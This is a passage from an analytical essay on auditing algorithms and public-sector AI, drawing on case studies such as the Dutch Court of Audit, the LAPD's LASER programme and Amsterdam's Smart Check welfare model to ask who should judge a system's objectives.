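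*Saving Face* also warns that improving representation can reduce people's privacy. After Gender Shades, the pursuit of equal accuracy encouraged IBM to collect more faces, and it compiled a more diverse dataset of about a million photographs that people had posted on Flickr. These users had chosen licences that let others reuse the pictures, but could hardly have known that IBM would use them to develop facial recognition.

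### Did better accuracy make surveillance easier to defend?

Campaigners against facial recognition worried that fixing its errors would remove the most persuasive objection to it. Greater accuracy can also increase the number of mistakes if it encourages wider use. Suppose police scan 10,000 faces a month and the software wrongly flags ten of them, or one in 1,000. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000 and the police respond by scanning 500,000 faces a month, the software wrongly flags 50.

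The events of 2020 seem to contradict this worry. During the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to US police until Congress regulated it. IBM and Microsoft took these steps even though they had already made their software much more accurate. Several cities had also banned their police or other agencies from using the technology, beginning with San Francisco in 2019. Supporters of restrictions often cited Gender Shades, but the protests and earlier campaigns over police surveillance clearly mattered too, and nobody can say how much the audit contributed.

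The restrictions have held unevenly since then. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the features that guessed people's gender, age and emotions, partly because customers could use them to discriminate. IBM, however, signed a contract in 2023 to build the British government a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. The moratoria did little to limit supply, because police forces could buy from specialist companies such as Clearview AI.

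New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 but in 2022 allowed it again for violent crimes. San Francisco kept its ban, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other forces to run searches for them.

Virginia provides the clearest support for the campaigners' worry. In 2021 the state barred local police from using facial recognition without specific permission from the legislature. A year later legislators gave that permission, provided that the software correctly identified at least 98% of people in a relevant NIST test and that its performance varied little by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The Metropolitan Police in London has likewise defended its live scanning of crowds by citing a 2023 test that found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between ethnic groups at the settings it uses.

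Neither example proves that accuracy caused the policy change. Concern about violent crime rose after 2020, and legislators may have wanted to lift the bans anyway and cited accuracy as a convenient safeguard. Even so, they could use a passed test to answer the complaint about bias, which is how the legitimacy step is supposed to work. The test did not address the concerns of people who objected to being scanned at all.

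Microsoft's decision is evidence against the claim that investing in a system's accuracy makes a company less willing to abandon the system's objective. The company had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5%, or about four of the roughly 270 in the benchmark, and four years later it announced that it would stop guessing gender. Gender classification was a small part of Microsoft's business, though, and the company might have defended a more profitable feature much harder.

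### Would the values be easier to challenge without an audit?

An explicit criterion is easier to criticise than a hidden one. Researchers could object to the health software's use of cost, for instance, because they knew its training target. Power accepts a version of this point. The 2019 paper argues that accounting can make a value visible and easier to act on, so an audit may strengthen a value that an organisation would otherwise neglect. Equal accuracy for darker-skinned women was one such neglected value in 2017.

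A published number can hide some of the choices behind it. AI Now argues that reducing fairness to metrics disguises subjective assumptions. A job seeker who reads an impact ratio of 0.85 cannot tell from it why the audit counts people above the median, or why it ignores age. Challenging a criterion also takes time and expertise, and tenants turned away by a landlord's software usually have less of both than the company that sells it.

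Criteria do get revised. Buolamwini and Gebru used a dermatologists' scale of six skin types, but noted that three of the six cover people usually perceived as white. In 2022 Google adopted a ten-tone scale that covers darker skin in more detail. *U.S. News* began counting part-time law students in 2009, which closed the loophole that had left them out. It changed its formula more drastically in 2023, after Yale, Harvard and other leading schools stopped cooperating. By then the annual rankings were more than 30 years old, and the schools that forced the change had the least to lose by withdrawing.

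These revisions mostly improved the measurement without changing its purpose. Google's scale helps developers test for equal performance more precisely, and *U.S. News* still ranks law schools. An entrenched value could survive many such changes, so the argument is stronger for objectives than for metrics, although companies sometimes abandon objectives too, as IBM and Microsoft did.

Values can also persist without any audit. Before Gender Shades, developers judged their software on benchmarks dominated by lighter-skinned men. These benchmarks entrenched values much as audits are said to, because a high score looked like general success and gave developers little reason to collect images of other faces. Gender Shades, an outside audit with a different criterion, disrupted this. Abolishing audits would have left the older benchmarks in place, along with the assumptions built into them about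 whose faces mattered.

Gender Shades also differed from the audits that the argument fits best. Nobody hired Buolamwini and Gebru, they issued no certificate, and the companies had no say in the criterion. Entrenchment seems more likely when a law names a criterion, the audited companies help define it, and passing brings them a legal or commercial benefit. Audits under the Digital Services Act come closer to meeting these conditions.

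### Telling entrenchment from persistence

An audit entrenches a criterion or its values when it makes them harder to change. A criterion may also last for decades because it works well, because nobody has proposed a better one, or because officials have been too busy to revise it. Testing for entrenchment therefore requires a comparison with similar cases that had no audit.

Suppose 40 cities use the letting software and judge it by how well it predicts eviction filings. Twenty of them, chosen by lottery, must audit it every year against that criterion. Five years later, a study shows that filings are a poor proxy for unpaid rent, and every city is free to switch to payment records.

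| Cities that switch within two years | With audits | Without audits | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 | The audits slowed the change |
| Result B | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | The old proxy merely persisted |
| Result C | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | The audits helped critics |

With so few cities, even result A would be weak evidence, because a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in nine. The experiment would also test only a change of proxy. To learn whether audits protect the objective, researchers would have to count the cities that stopped ranking tenants by risk.

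Governments rarely assign audit laws at random, but researchers could test parts of the argument more easily. They could show housing officials a complaint that screening software shuts out people with irregular incomes, and tell half of them that the software had passed an audit of racial disparities. If those officials took the complaint less seriously than the others did, the audit would have lent legitimacy to something it never examined. Researchers could also read officials' responses to proposed changes in a criterion. A refusal to adopt a better measure would be direct evidence that compliance costs entrench criteria if officials objected that companies had already paid to comply with the old one, but not if they doubted that the new one was better.

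To avoid sampling on the dependent variable, researchers would have to track every criterion in a field from its adoption, including those that regulators soon dropped. That requires good records, and New York's are already incomplete.

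## Who has audited the objective itself, and how?

Most audits take the objective as given, but a few reviews have come closer to questioning it. Public auditors, a police inspector general, journalists and people subject to the systems carried out these reviews, and none of the audited organisations set the terms of its own review. Some reviewers asked whether a programme had a clear aim and achieved it. Those who asked whether the aim was justified mostly had no official power.

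### Performance audits and their legal limit

National audit offices check government accounts, and many also conduct performance audits, which examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness of public programmes. Suppose the city's housing office buys the letting software itself and uses it to choose tenants for 2,000 public flats. Auditors would assess economy by asking whether the office could have bought an equally good tool for less, efficiency by asking how much staff time each letting now takes, and effectiveness by asking whether arrears fell. If 6% of rent went unpaid before the purchase and 6% still does, the programme has not achieved its aim, even if the tool passes every fairness test. But the auditors would still not have asked whether a public landlord should favour the tenants least likely to fall behind on rent.

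In Britain, section 6 of the National Audit Act 1983 lets the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, examine how economically, efficiently and effectively public bodies use their resources, but does not entitle the auditor to question the merits of their policy objectives. Public bodies often have several objectives, though, and an auditor can report that pursuing one undermines another. If the housing office had also promised to house people in the greatest need, an auditor could report that the tool was working against that promise.

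ISSAI 3000, the international standard for performance audits, uses the same three tests. Under ISSAI 300, which sets out the underlying principles, auditors should not question the legislature's intentions and decisions, but they may examine whether flaws in a law have prevented it from achieving its objectives. Each audit office's powers still depend on national law.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has no equivalent of the British bar in its mandate to evaluate programmes. Its auditing standards let auditors compare a programme with alternatives and analyse policy proposals. In 2013 the GAO examined a programme in which airport officers gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception, and questioned those who scored above a threshold. Drawing on reviews of more than 400 studies, it found that people detect deception from such cues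 no better than chance, or only slightly better. It recommended limiting the programme's funding until there was evidence that it worked. Its finding on effectiveness was a reason to stop screening passengers this way, although the GAO never disputed that airports should look for terrorists.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has a broad remit, which includes checking each year how ministers account for spending, operational management and policy results (Irrgang, 2021, *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*). The Court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) concluded that the government's algorithms centred on the government's interests and not on those of private citizens. This conclusion is about whom the algorithms serve in general, not about any particular algorithm.

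For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms chosen for their risk, their effect on citizens and businesses, and their spread across different fields. The government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court used a framework it had written after consulting many government organisations. The framework covers governance, data and models, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Three algorithms met all the requirements, including one that decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

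The Court's audit mainly tested conformity, although the auditors, not the auditees, had the final say on the criteria. It also touched on validity, finding that the National Office for Identity Data could not independently check whether an algorithm it had bought judged passport photographs correctly. The police did not check for bias in the Criminality Anticipation System (CAS), which forecast where and when incidents were likely. The Court recommended regular checks for bias, but did not address whether the police should forecast crime by neighbourhood at all.

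The Court also warned against assuming that switching an algorithm off is safe. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). In parliament, Mutluer, Van Baarle and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius discussed the objection that the Court had tested the police against general data-protection law instead of the law on police data (*Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*, 2022). NL Times reported in February 2026 that the police had discontinued CAS, but this was nearly four years after the audit, so it is hard to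 credit the audit with that decision.

A later review, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), came closer to the question of purpose. For the review, 70 organisations listed 433 AI systems that they used or had used, and acknowledged that they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. An auditor can check whether an organisation has asked if a system is worth using, without the auditor having to answer that question. Such a check would probably be allowed even under a limit like the British one.

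A finding about validity can also lead an organisation to reconsider its use of a tool. In February 2026, government inspectors found that the Dutch probation service was assessing offenders with a system built on old data about Swedish prisoners (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The system underestimated the risk of reoffending in most cases. The service stopped using it and began to review how it uses risk assessment programmes.

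### Los Angeles looks for a programme's goal

The Los Angeles police launched Operation LASER in 2011 and had extended it to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by 2018. Its designers compared it to using laser surgery to remove tumours. In one part of the programme, analysts gave people points for gang membership, parole or probation, recent violent-crime arrests and incidents involving guns. They added a point for each "quality police contact", so police attention could raise a score. Each area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers as "Chronic Offenders". Officers might then write to them, visit them or check whether they were obeying their parole conditions, although the standard bulletin stated that the person was "not wanted at this time".

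The pressure for a review came from outside the police. According to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, published a critical report in May 2018 and asked the inspector general to investigate. That August the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian panel that oversees the department, ordered a review of LASER, PredPol (software that predicted where vehicle crime would occur over the next 12 hours) and a survey platform. Courthouse News noted that the review left out another policing tool, the Suspicious Activity Program.

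The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, which works for the commission and not for the police chief, examined the LASER programme in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Investigators analysed the police databases, requested internal documents and interviewed staff in eight areas. Their first task was to establish what LASER was for and whether officers' practices served that goal.

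They could not find a clear goal. The original plan was to arrest violent offenders and remove them from their neighbourhoods. Later documents suggested that the aim was to deter them, and some areas seemed to use the list only to keep track of people. The inspector general noted that each goal needs its own measure of success. Arresting three of the 12 people on an area's list in one month would be progress if the goal is to remove offenders, but a bad sign if the goal is to deter them. Until someone chose between these goals, no metric could show whether the programme worked.

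The selection of people was just as inconsistent. Five of the eight areas accepted informal suggestions from officers, two did not use the points, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Among the 255 with detailed scores, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for violent crime.

The evidence on effectiveness was weak too. LASER also marked out zones for extra patrols, and violent crime there fell by 5% between 2017 and 2018, compared with 4% outside the zones. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 areas. Up to a third of the police time recorded in the zones came from cars parked at police buildings. For PredPol, one system recorded 3,877 hours of patrols in an area and another system recorded 901. The inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of these figures.

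The inspector general did not recommend ending either programme, but asked for written goals, limits on contact with listed people and a way for them to appeal, to the extent that the department continued the programmes. The recommendations left open whether police should keep ranked lists of people they do not currently suspect of a crime. The department had already suspended entries to its database in August 2018. Police Magazine (2019) reported that in April 2019 Chief Michel Moore planned to scrap the chronic-offender programme in response to the audit and to criticism from privacy groups. The department gave up PredPol a year later, citing financial constraints during the pandemic.

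The inspector general's review found that the list's racial make-up was close to that of people arrested for violent crime. Black people, for example, made up 31% of active Chronic Offenders and 34% of those arrested. The coalition's criticism went further. According to Courthouse News, it objected that the programmes relied on data collected through racial profiling. If so, arrests are the wrong baseline, because the same profiling may have shaped both figures.

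### Settling facts or debating the question

*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) explains this difference with a coin toss. One auditor might test whether the coin is fair, and another might watch for tricks by the person tossing it. Neither audit can establish whether a coin toss should decide the matter. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Bruno Latour, the paper distinguishes audits of "matters-of-fact", which try to settle a specific empirical question, from audits of "matters-of-concern", which leave people free to disagree about what the question is and how to investigate it.

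The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition used a diagram of an "algorithmic ecology" to place predictive policing among the institutions and ideas that sustain it. The coalition named housing developers and property values as key parts of this system. An audit of PredPol's accuracy would not have covered property values, but the diagram does not prove that they influence policing. That would require evidence, for instance, that patrols increase when developers buy land, even where crime has not risen.

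Another example from Geiger and colleagues is ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that alerts police to sounds like gunfire. The company offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its source code but not its data. The group declined, partly because the code would not have settled anything without the data. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy organisation, instead used public records to examine police responses to ShotSpotter alerts over 21 months, and found that officers reported no crime in 86% of cases. According to a rebuttal the company commissioned, the records were incomplete and a shooting could have occurred without leaving a report.

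That reply is fair about accuracy, since a gunman may leave before the police arrive, but it does not answer the concern about overpolicing. Officers still arrive in the monitored neighbourhoods on the alert for a gunman, usually without finding a crime to report. Even if the microphones were perfectly accurate, there would still be the question of which neighbourhoods should have them and who should decide.

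Investigators without official powers often lack the evidence to settle the facts. Amnesty International studied Denmark's welfare-fraud algorithms between 2022 and 2024. The contractor NNIT withheld details of its agreements with the authorities, citing confidentiality, according to the researchers' account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

Geiger and colleagues judge the four audits they discuss partly by whether each one built the public's capacity to hold institutions to account. By that standard, even the blocked attempts to audit ShotSpotter succeeded, because the company's secrecy motivated activists. The standard is too generous to show that such audits work, because if both disclosure and secrecy count as success, almost any campaign that attracts attention will pass. A stricter test would be whether residents gained information or influence.

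### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019. When someone applied for benefits, a caseworker decided whether to send the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the Smart Check model would let it investigate fewer people while catching more applications with serious errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the project. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details.

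The developers chose a type of model whose scoring method people can inspect. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not on gender, nationality or age. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and compared its errors across groups. For the first version, how the results compared between people with and without Dutch nationality depended on the measure used.

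| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

This is the same conflict as in the COMPAS case, but here the city openly chose the second measure, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To reduce the gap, the developers changed how much each training case counted. Applications that had needed investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality, and applications that had not needed it counted for more if the applicant had a non-Western nationality. The gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap on the last measure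 grew, and so did the bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked.

The developers also tested the caseworkers, a comparison that New York's law does not require. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

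In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the nationality bias now went against Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

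### The objection that testing could not answer

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council did not. The council was a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented them. It first heard about the project in autumn 2021, and its comments persuaded the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. The council considered the method disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

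Suppose 1,000 people apply, 30 of them fraudulently, and caseworkers investigate 70 people: all 30 fraudulent applicants and 40 honest ones. With a better model, they might catch the same 30 by investigating 60 people. The city's case for the model is that it would spare ten honest applicants an investigation. The council could accept every number and still object to giving 970 honest people a suspicion score to catch the other 30, and more testing would not have resolved that disagreement. The city could answer that a caseworker already reads all 1,000 applications. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought checking someone's papers was different from predicting their behaviour from data about the past.

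De Zwart also questioned the choice of problem, asking why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of recipients.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and some staff had wanted another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". His stated reason concerned the model's performance, not the council's objection to profiling applicants, so the city might have continued despite that objection if the pilot had gone well.

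Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this a decision in favour of the old process, although the city did not present it as one. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and adds that the council had always said so.

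The journalists could check much of this because the city granted their request for records and ran the journalists' tests on its confidential data, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests this as a model for auditing public algorithms without breaking privacy law, but acknowledges that the journalists had to trust the city's numbers and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

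The city's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use. The city used the Court of Audit's framework and several impact assessments to manage the model's risks. When last changed in September 2025, the entry still described the model as fairer and more effective than staff, although the pilot had contradicted this.

### What the cases have in common

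The reviewers in these cases did not depend on the auditee for their fees or their scope. The Court of Audit chose its own subjects, the police commission instructed the inspector general, and the journalists chose to investigate Smart Check themselves. Most could also see internal records, as could the researchers who exposed the flaw in the US health tool and METR's investigators at OpenAI. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had much less access, but that may have mattered less for its purposes, because objecting to lists of suspected future offenders takes less inside information than measuring whether the lists reduce crime.

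Few bodies had both official powers and the willingness to question the objective. The Court and the inspector general could demand evidence, but they mostly examined how agencies ran their programmes. The Participation Council and the coalition challenged the programmes themselves but could not stop them.

These few cases can't show how often such audits succeed, because an audit that questioned an objective and changed nothing would attract less attention. They also can't show that independence, access and a voice for affected people made these audits succeed, since many public auditors have independence and access but never question an objective.

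The voice of affected people was the least secure of the three. In January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended, Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The municipality has since set up a new advisory council. Under the *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), welfare clients or representatives of their organisations must hold at least six of its maximum of 12 seats.

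## Should auditors judge objectives, or should someone else?

Amsterdam's Participation Council judged Smart Check's objective but could not stop the project, while Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved it. One response would be to let auditors reject an objective. The alternative is to leave that decision to politicians, regulators or the people affected, and have auditors supply the evidence.

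### The case against auditors as judges

Voters don't choose the private firms that carry out many audits. If an accounting firm ruled that a city should not rank tenants by risk, landlords and tenants who disagreed could not vote the firm out. British law keeps even public auditors from questioning the merits of policy objectives.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, makes a similar objection to the private bodies that write technical standards. It argues that there is a "democratic deficit" when governments leave political trade-offs to private actors who don't answer to the public. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, drew up safety standards for steam boilers. That needed little democratic oversight, because everyone agreed that riverboats should not explode. People agree less about what counts as discrimination. A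 2021 report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) offers statistical measures of bias, but judges, juries and regulators decide discrimination cases by weighing statistics alongside legislation and precedent.

The public may not be able to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that forbids sharing them. Hadfield and Clark object to private bodies making these choices at all, so more open committees would not satisfy them. An auditor who ruled on objectives would face the same objection.

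Auditors have no special competence in values. An auditor may be able to establish whether arrears fell after a city bought its letting software, but knows no better than a tenant whether a public landlord should favour reliable payers. Two auditors with identical evidence might reach opposite verdicts because one worries more about unpaid rent and the other about homelessness, and clients could then hire whichever auditor shared their views. The AI Now Institute finds that "socio-technical" audits, which look beyond the software to its social setting, are prone to vague benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier AI to give justified confidence even to people strongly sceptical of the companies. That is easier if the verdict rests on evidence that both supporters and sceptics accept.

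### An objective is already a choice

Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not replace legislators, courts or affected communities. But they argue that the objective of an AI system "is already a policy choice", and that treating it as a fixed technical specification shields it from scrutiny. They call the result "bias laundering", which can happen without anyone concealing anything. An institution turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, an auditor checks the system with compliance metrics, and the choice reaches the public with the authority of an audit.

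This argument shows that someone should examine the objective, but not that an auditor should make the final judgment about it. It also shows that an auditor's silence can mislead. If an auditor reports that a tool meets every criterion but doesn't say who chose its objective, readers may assume that someone has checked the objective too.

Some disputes about purpose are also disputes about facts. When a city defends a fraud detector by saying it saves money, an auditor can test that claim without taking a position on welfare policy. A middle position is therefore for the auditor to report who chose the objective, why, and on what evidence, and for another body to decide whether to accept it. This answers most of the democratic objection. Auditors would still have some discretion over which alternatives to mention and which costs to count. A public list of questions can limit that discretion,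 much as Lam and colleagues' list of criteria does for compliance audits.

### The power test in a welfare office

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a four-question "power test." They do not report trying it out, so illustrating how it might work requires a hypothetical case.

A county pays a housing allowance to 20,000 households and buys software to find overpayments. The software flags 1,000 households a year, and the county suspends their payments until they send in new documents. Of these, 400 had been overpaid by an average of $900, so the county recovers $360,000. The software and extra staff cost $210,000, leaving a net saving of $150,000. An ordinary audit confirms the saving and finds equal error rates across racial groups.

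| Question | What the auditor looks for | What the auditor finds in the county |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, why they chose AI, and what would happen without it | The finance director chose it. Nobody considered using the same records to find households that receive too little |
| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data and the model, and whether the county can test the system or leave it | The vendor can refuse independent tests. If the county cancels, it loses access to its case notes |
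| Who benefits, and who bears the errors? | How savings, delays and paperwork fall on different people | The county keeps the savings, and 600 correctly paid households do the paperwork |
| Who can contest the decision? | Whether people can correct their data, reach a responsible official and get a timely remedy | An appeal takes 11 weeks, but a typical suspension lasts three |

The third question changes the calculation. Suppose each of the 600 correctly paid households spends ten hours on documents and waits three weeks for an allowance of $150 a week. Together they do 6,000 hours of unpaid work and wait for $270,000 in allowances. At $15 an hour, the work alone is worth $90,000, or 60% of the county's net saving. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to count such burdens as part of the system's performance.

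The auditor can report all this without ruling on whether the county should look for overpayments. The elected county board might reasonably decide to, because the money is public and a household overpaid for years can end up with a large debt. The board could also keep paying households during the checks, which would remove the delays without changing the objective, or it could change the objective by telling the office to look for underpayments too.

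Who owns the software has little bearing on whether the objective is justified, but it affects whether the county can stop using the system if it decides to. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public contracts to specify whether an institution can switch off a system without losing essential data or services.

A larger gap in the test is that it can show that nobody outside the finance department was able to refuse the software, but it doesn't give anyone that power. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the test's questions to existing procurement reviews and impact assessments instead of creating a new agency. In the EU's fundamental-rights assessment, for example, they would make participation by affected groups mandatory for consequential public uses. The test would then have no more force than the review or assessment it was added to.

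### When the organisation decides for itself

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the US standards institute's risk management framework, calls for organisations to document a system's purpose, setting and likely effects before making "an initial go/no-go decision". They later determine whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. They should also consider viable alternatives that don't use AI.

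The organisation's executives take responsibility for these decisions, so those who can reject a system may be the same people who want it. How far they involve outsiders can depend on the organisation's policies. The framework is voluntary, and NIST's *AI RMF Playbook* lets organisations borrow "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as apply to them. Organisations don't have to publish their decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often they reject a system.

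US federal agencies have a stricter duty. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, gave them a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must state what the system is for and how it is expected to improve on existing processes, and must arrange an independent review before accepting the risk. It must stop using any system that lacks the safeguards, although its own chief AI officer can waive some of them.

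FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how agencies responded to the 3 April 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 90 high-impact uses in operation, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The General Services Administration had terminated none, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice had published no update. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified three uses between them as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Two of the three involved Microsoft's Copilot, so the new classification may well be right, but an agency that can reclassify its own systems can avoid the requirements.

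Agencies do sometimes stop using AI, but FedScoop attributes these withdrawals to missing safeguards. It gives no example of an agency that met the requirements and then gave up a system because its purpose was wrong.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI, deals with purpose more directly. Before the detailed questions, the project team has to explain whether it considered options without an algorithm and why it prefers AI. It must also show that the method is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The team has to check for social scoring and mass surveillance, because UNESCO's member states have agreed that nobody should use AI for either. Later, it lists the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately.

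These questions might have led the invented county to compare its software with a simple reminder letter. But UNESCO asks who has the final say "within the project team", and only encourages governments to publish the completed form. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a summary written with help from AI, covers trials in Colombia, Peru and Paraguay. Participants said the exercise made them examine issues they had not considered before, including how Bogotá's chatbot handled citizens' data. The published record does not detail what the institutions changed afterwards, so there is no evidence in it that any of them rejected a project.

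### Government sets the outcome, private firms devise the tests

Hadfield and Clark instead propose "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the government checks their results and can suspend or revoke their licences. Elected governments would make the political choices, and the private regulators would invent technical methods that governments struggle to develop.

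For the housing allowance, a state legislature might decide that no more than one in 1,000 correctly paid households should lose a payment because of an error. The county now wrongly suspends payments to about 30 in 1,000. One licensed regulator might test the software on past cases, while another might require a caseworker to phone each household before suspending its payments. The state would then count the wrongful suspensions under each regulator.

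Some outcomes are harder to count. For frontier AI, Hadfield and Clark suggest, as an example, the principle that a firm's tests must justify "high confidence" that a model will not help non-state actors make biological weapons. Government-appointed experts would decide what counts as high confidence. How much danger to tolerate is partly a value judgement, so these experts would still make some of the political choice, although they would answer to a government.

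The proposal is also better suited to controlling how a system behaves than to deciding whether it should exist. In one of its examples, drones with facial recognition, governments might limit how easily hackers can get into the software and require similar identification rates for different demographic groups. A drone that met both requirements would still identify people from the air. A legislature that objected to that could ban it without a regulatory market.

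Either the private regulator or the government could say no, but Hadfield and Clark admit that both might fail to. A private regulator might help its customers cheat to win business, and a government might not pay for proper oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that current versions of the idea let developers choose and pay their verifiers, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors.

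Connecticut is the first US state to try it, in a four-year pilot, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. The state may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates will help companies in court without fully shielding them from liability. Taking part is voluntary, so a company that is refused a certificate could still sell its product. Most of the law's provisions took effect in October 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), so it is too early to know whether verifiers will refuse anyone.

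Companies may not be keen to apply. Fathom, a non-profit, campaigns for these schemes, yet its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that industry demand for independent assurance is still too weak. As introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, but it is not yet law.

### Token participation and slow reviews

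Any of these schemes could give affected people a larger role, but they may still have no real influence. UNESCO asks project teams how much influence stakeholders will have but sets no minimum. The AI Now Institute objects that both technical and broader audits place the main burden of accountability on the people with the fewest resources. A claimant who spends evenings reading impact assessments gets little in return unless the county pays for that time and has to respond to the claimant's comments.

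A veto would have given Amsterdam's Participation Council real power, but its 15 members can't speak for every welfare claimant, and taxpayers have a stake too. Letting the council require elected politicians to vote publicly before a system goes live would be more defensible. The politicians could overrule the council, but only openly. Since claimants are a small minority of voters, they would still need courts to protect their rights.

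Reviews of purpose also take time. Teams typically complete UNESCO's questionnaire in one or two half-day sessions, which is too short to check whether the county's savings are real. A thorough review might take months, and delay can hurt people if the system would have helped them, for instance by finding households that receive too little. Ragnedda and Ruiu would keep the burden proportionate and offer standard templates to smaller organisations. A purpose also changes less often than a model, so the county would need a fresh review if it began using the scores to cut payments automatically, but not after every software update.

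Starting the review early probably matters more than finishing it quickly. Amsterdam had been working on Smart Check for about two years before the Participation Council heard of it. The longer a city waits to have someone ask whether it should build a system at all, the more it has already spent.

### Private objectives

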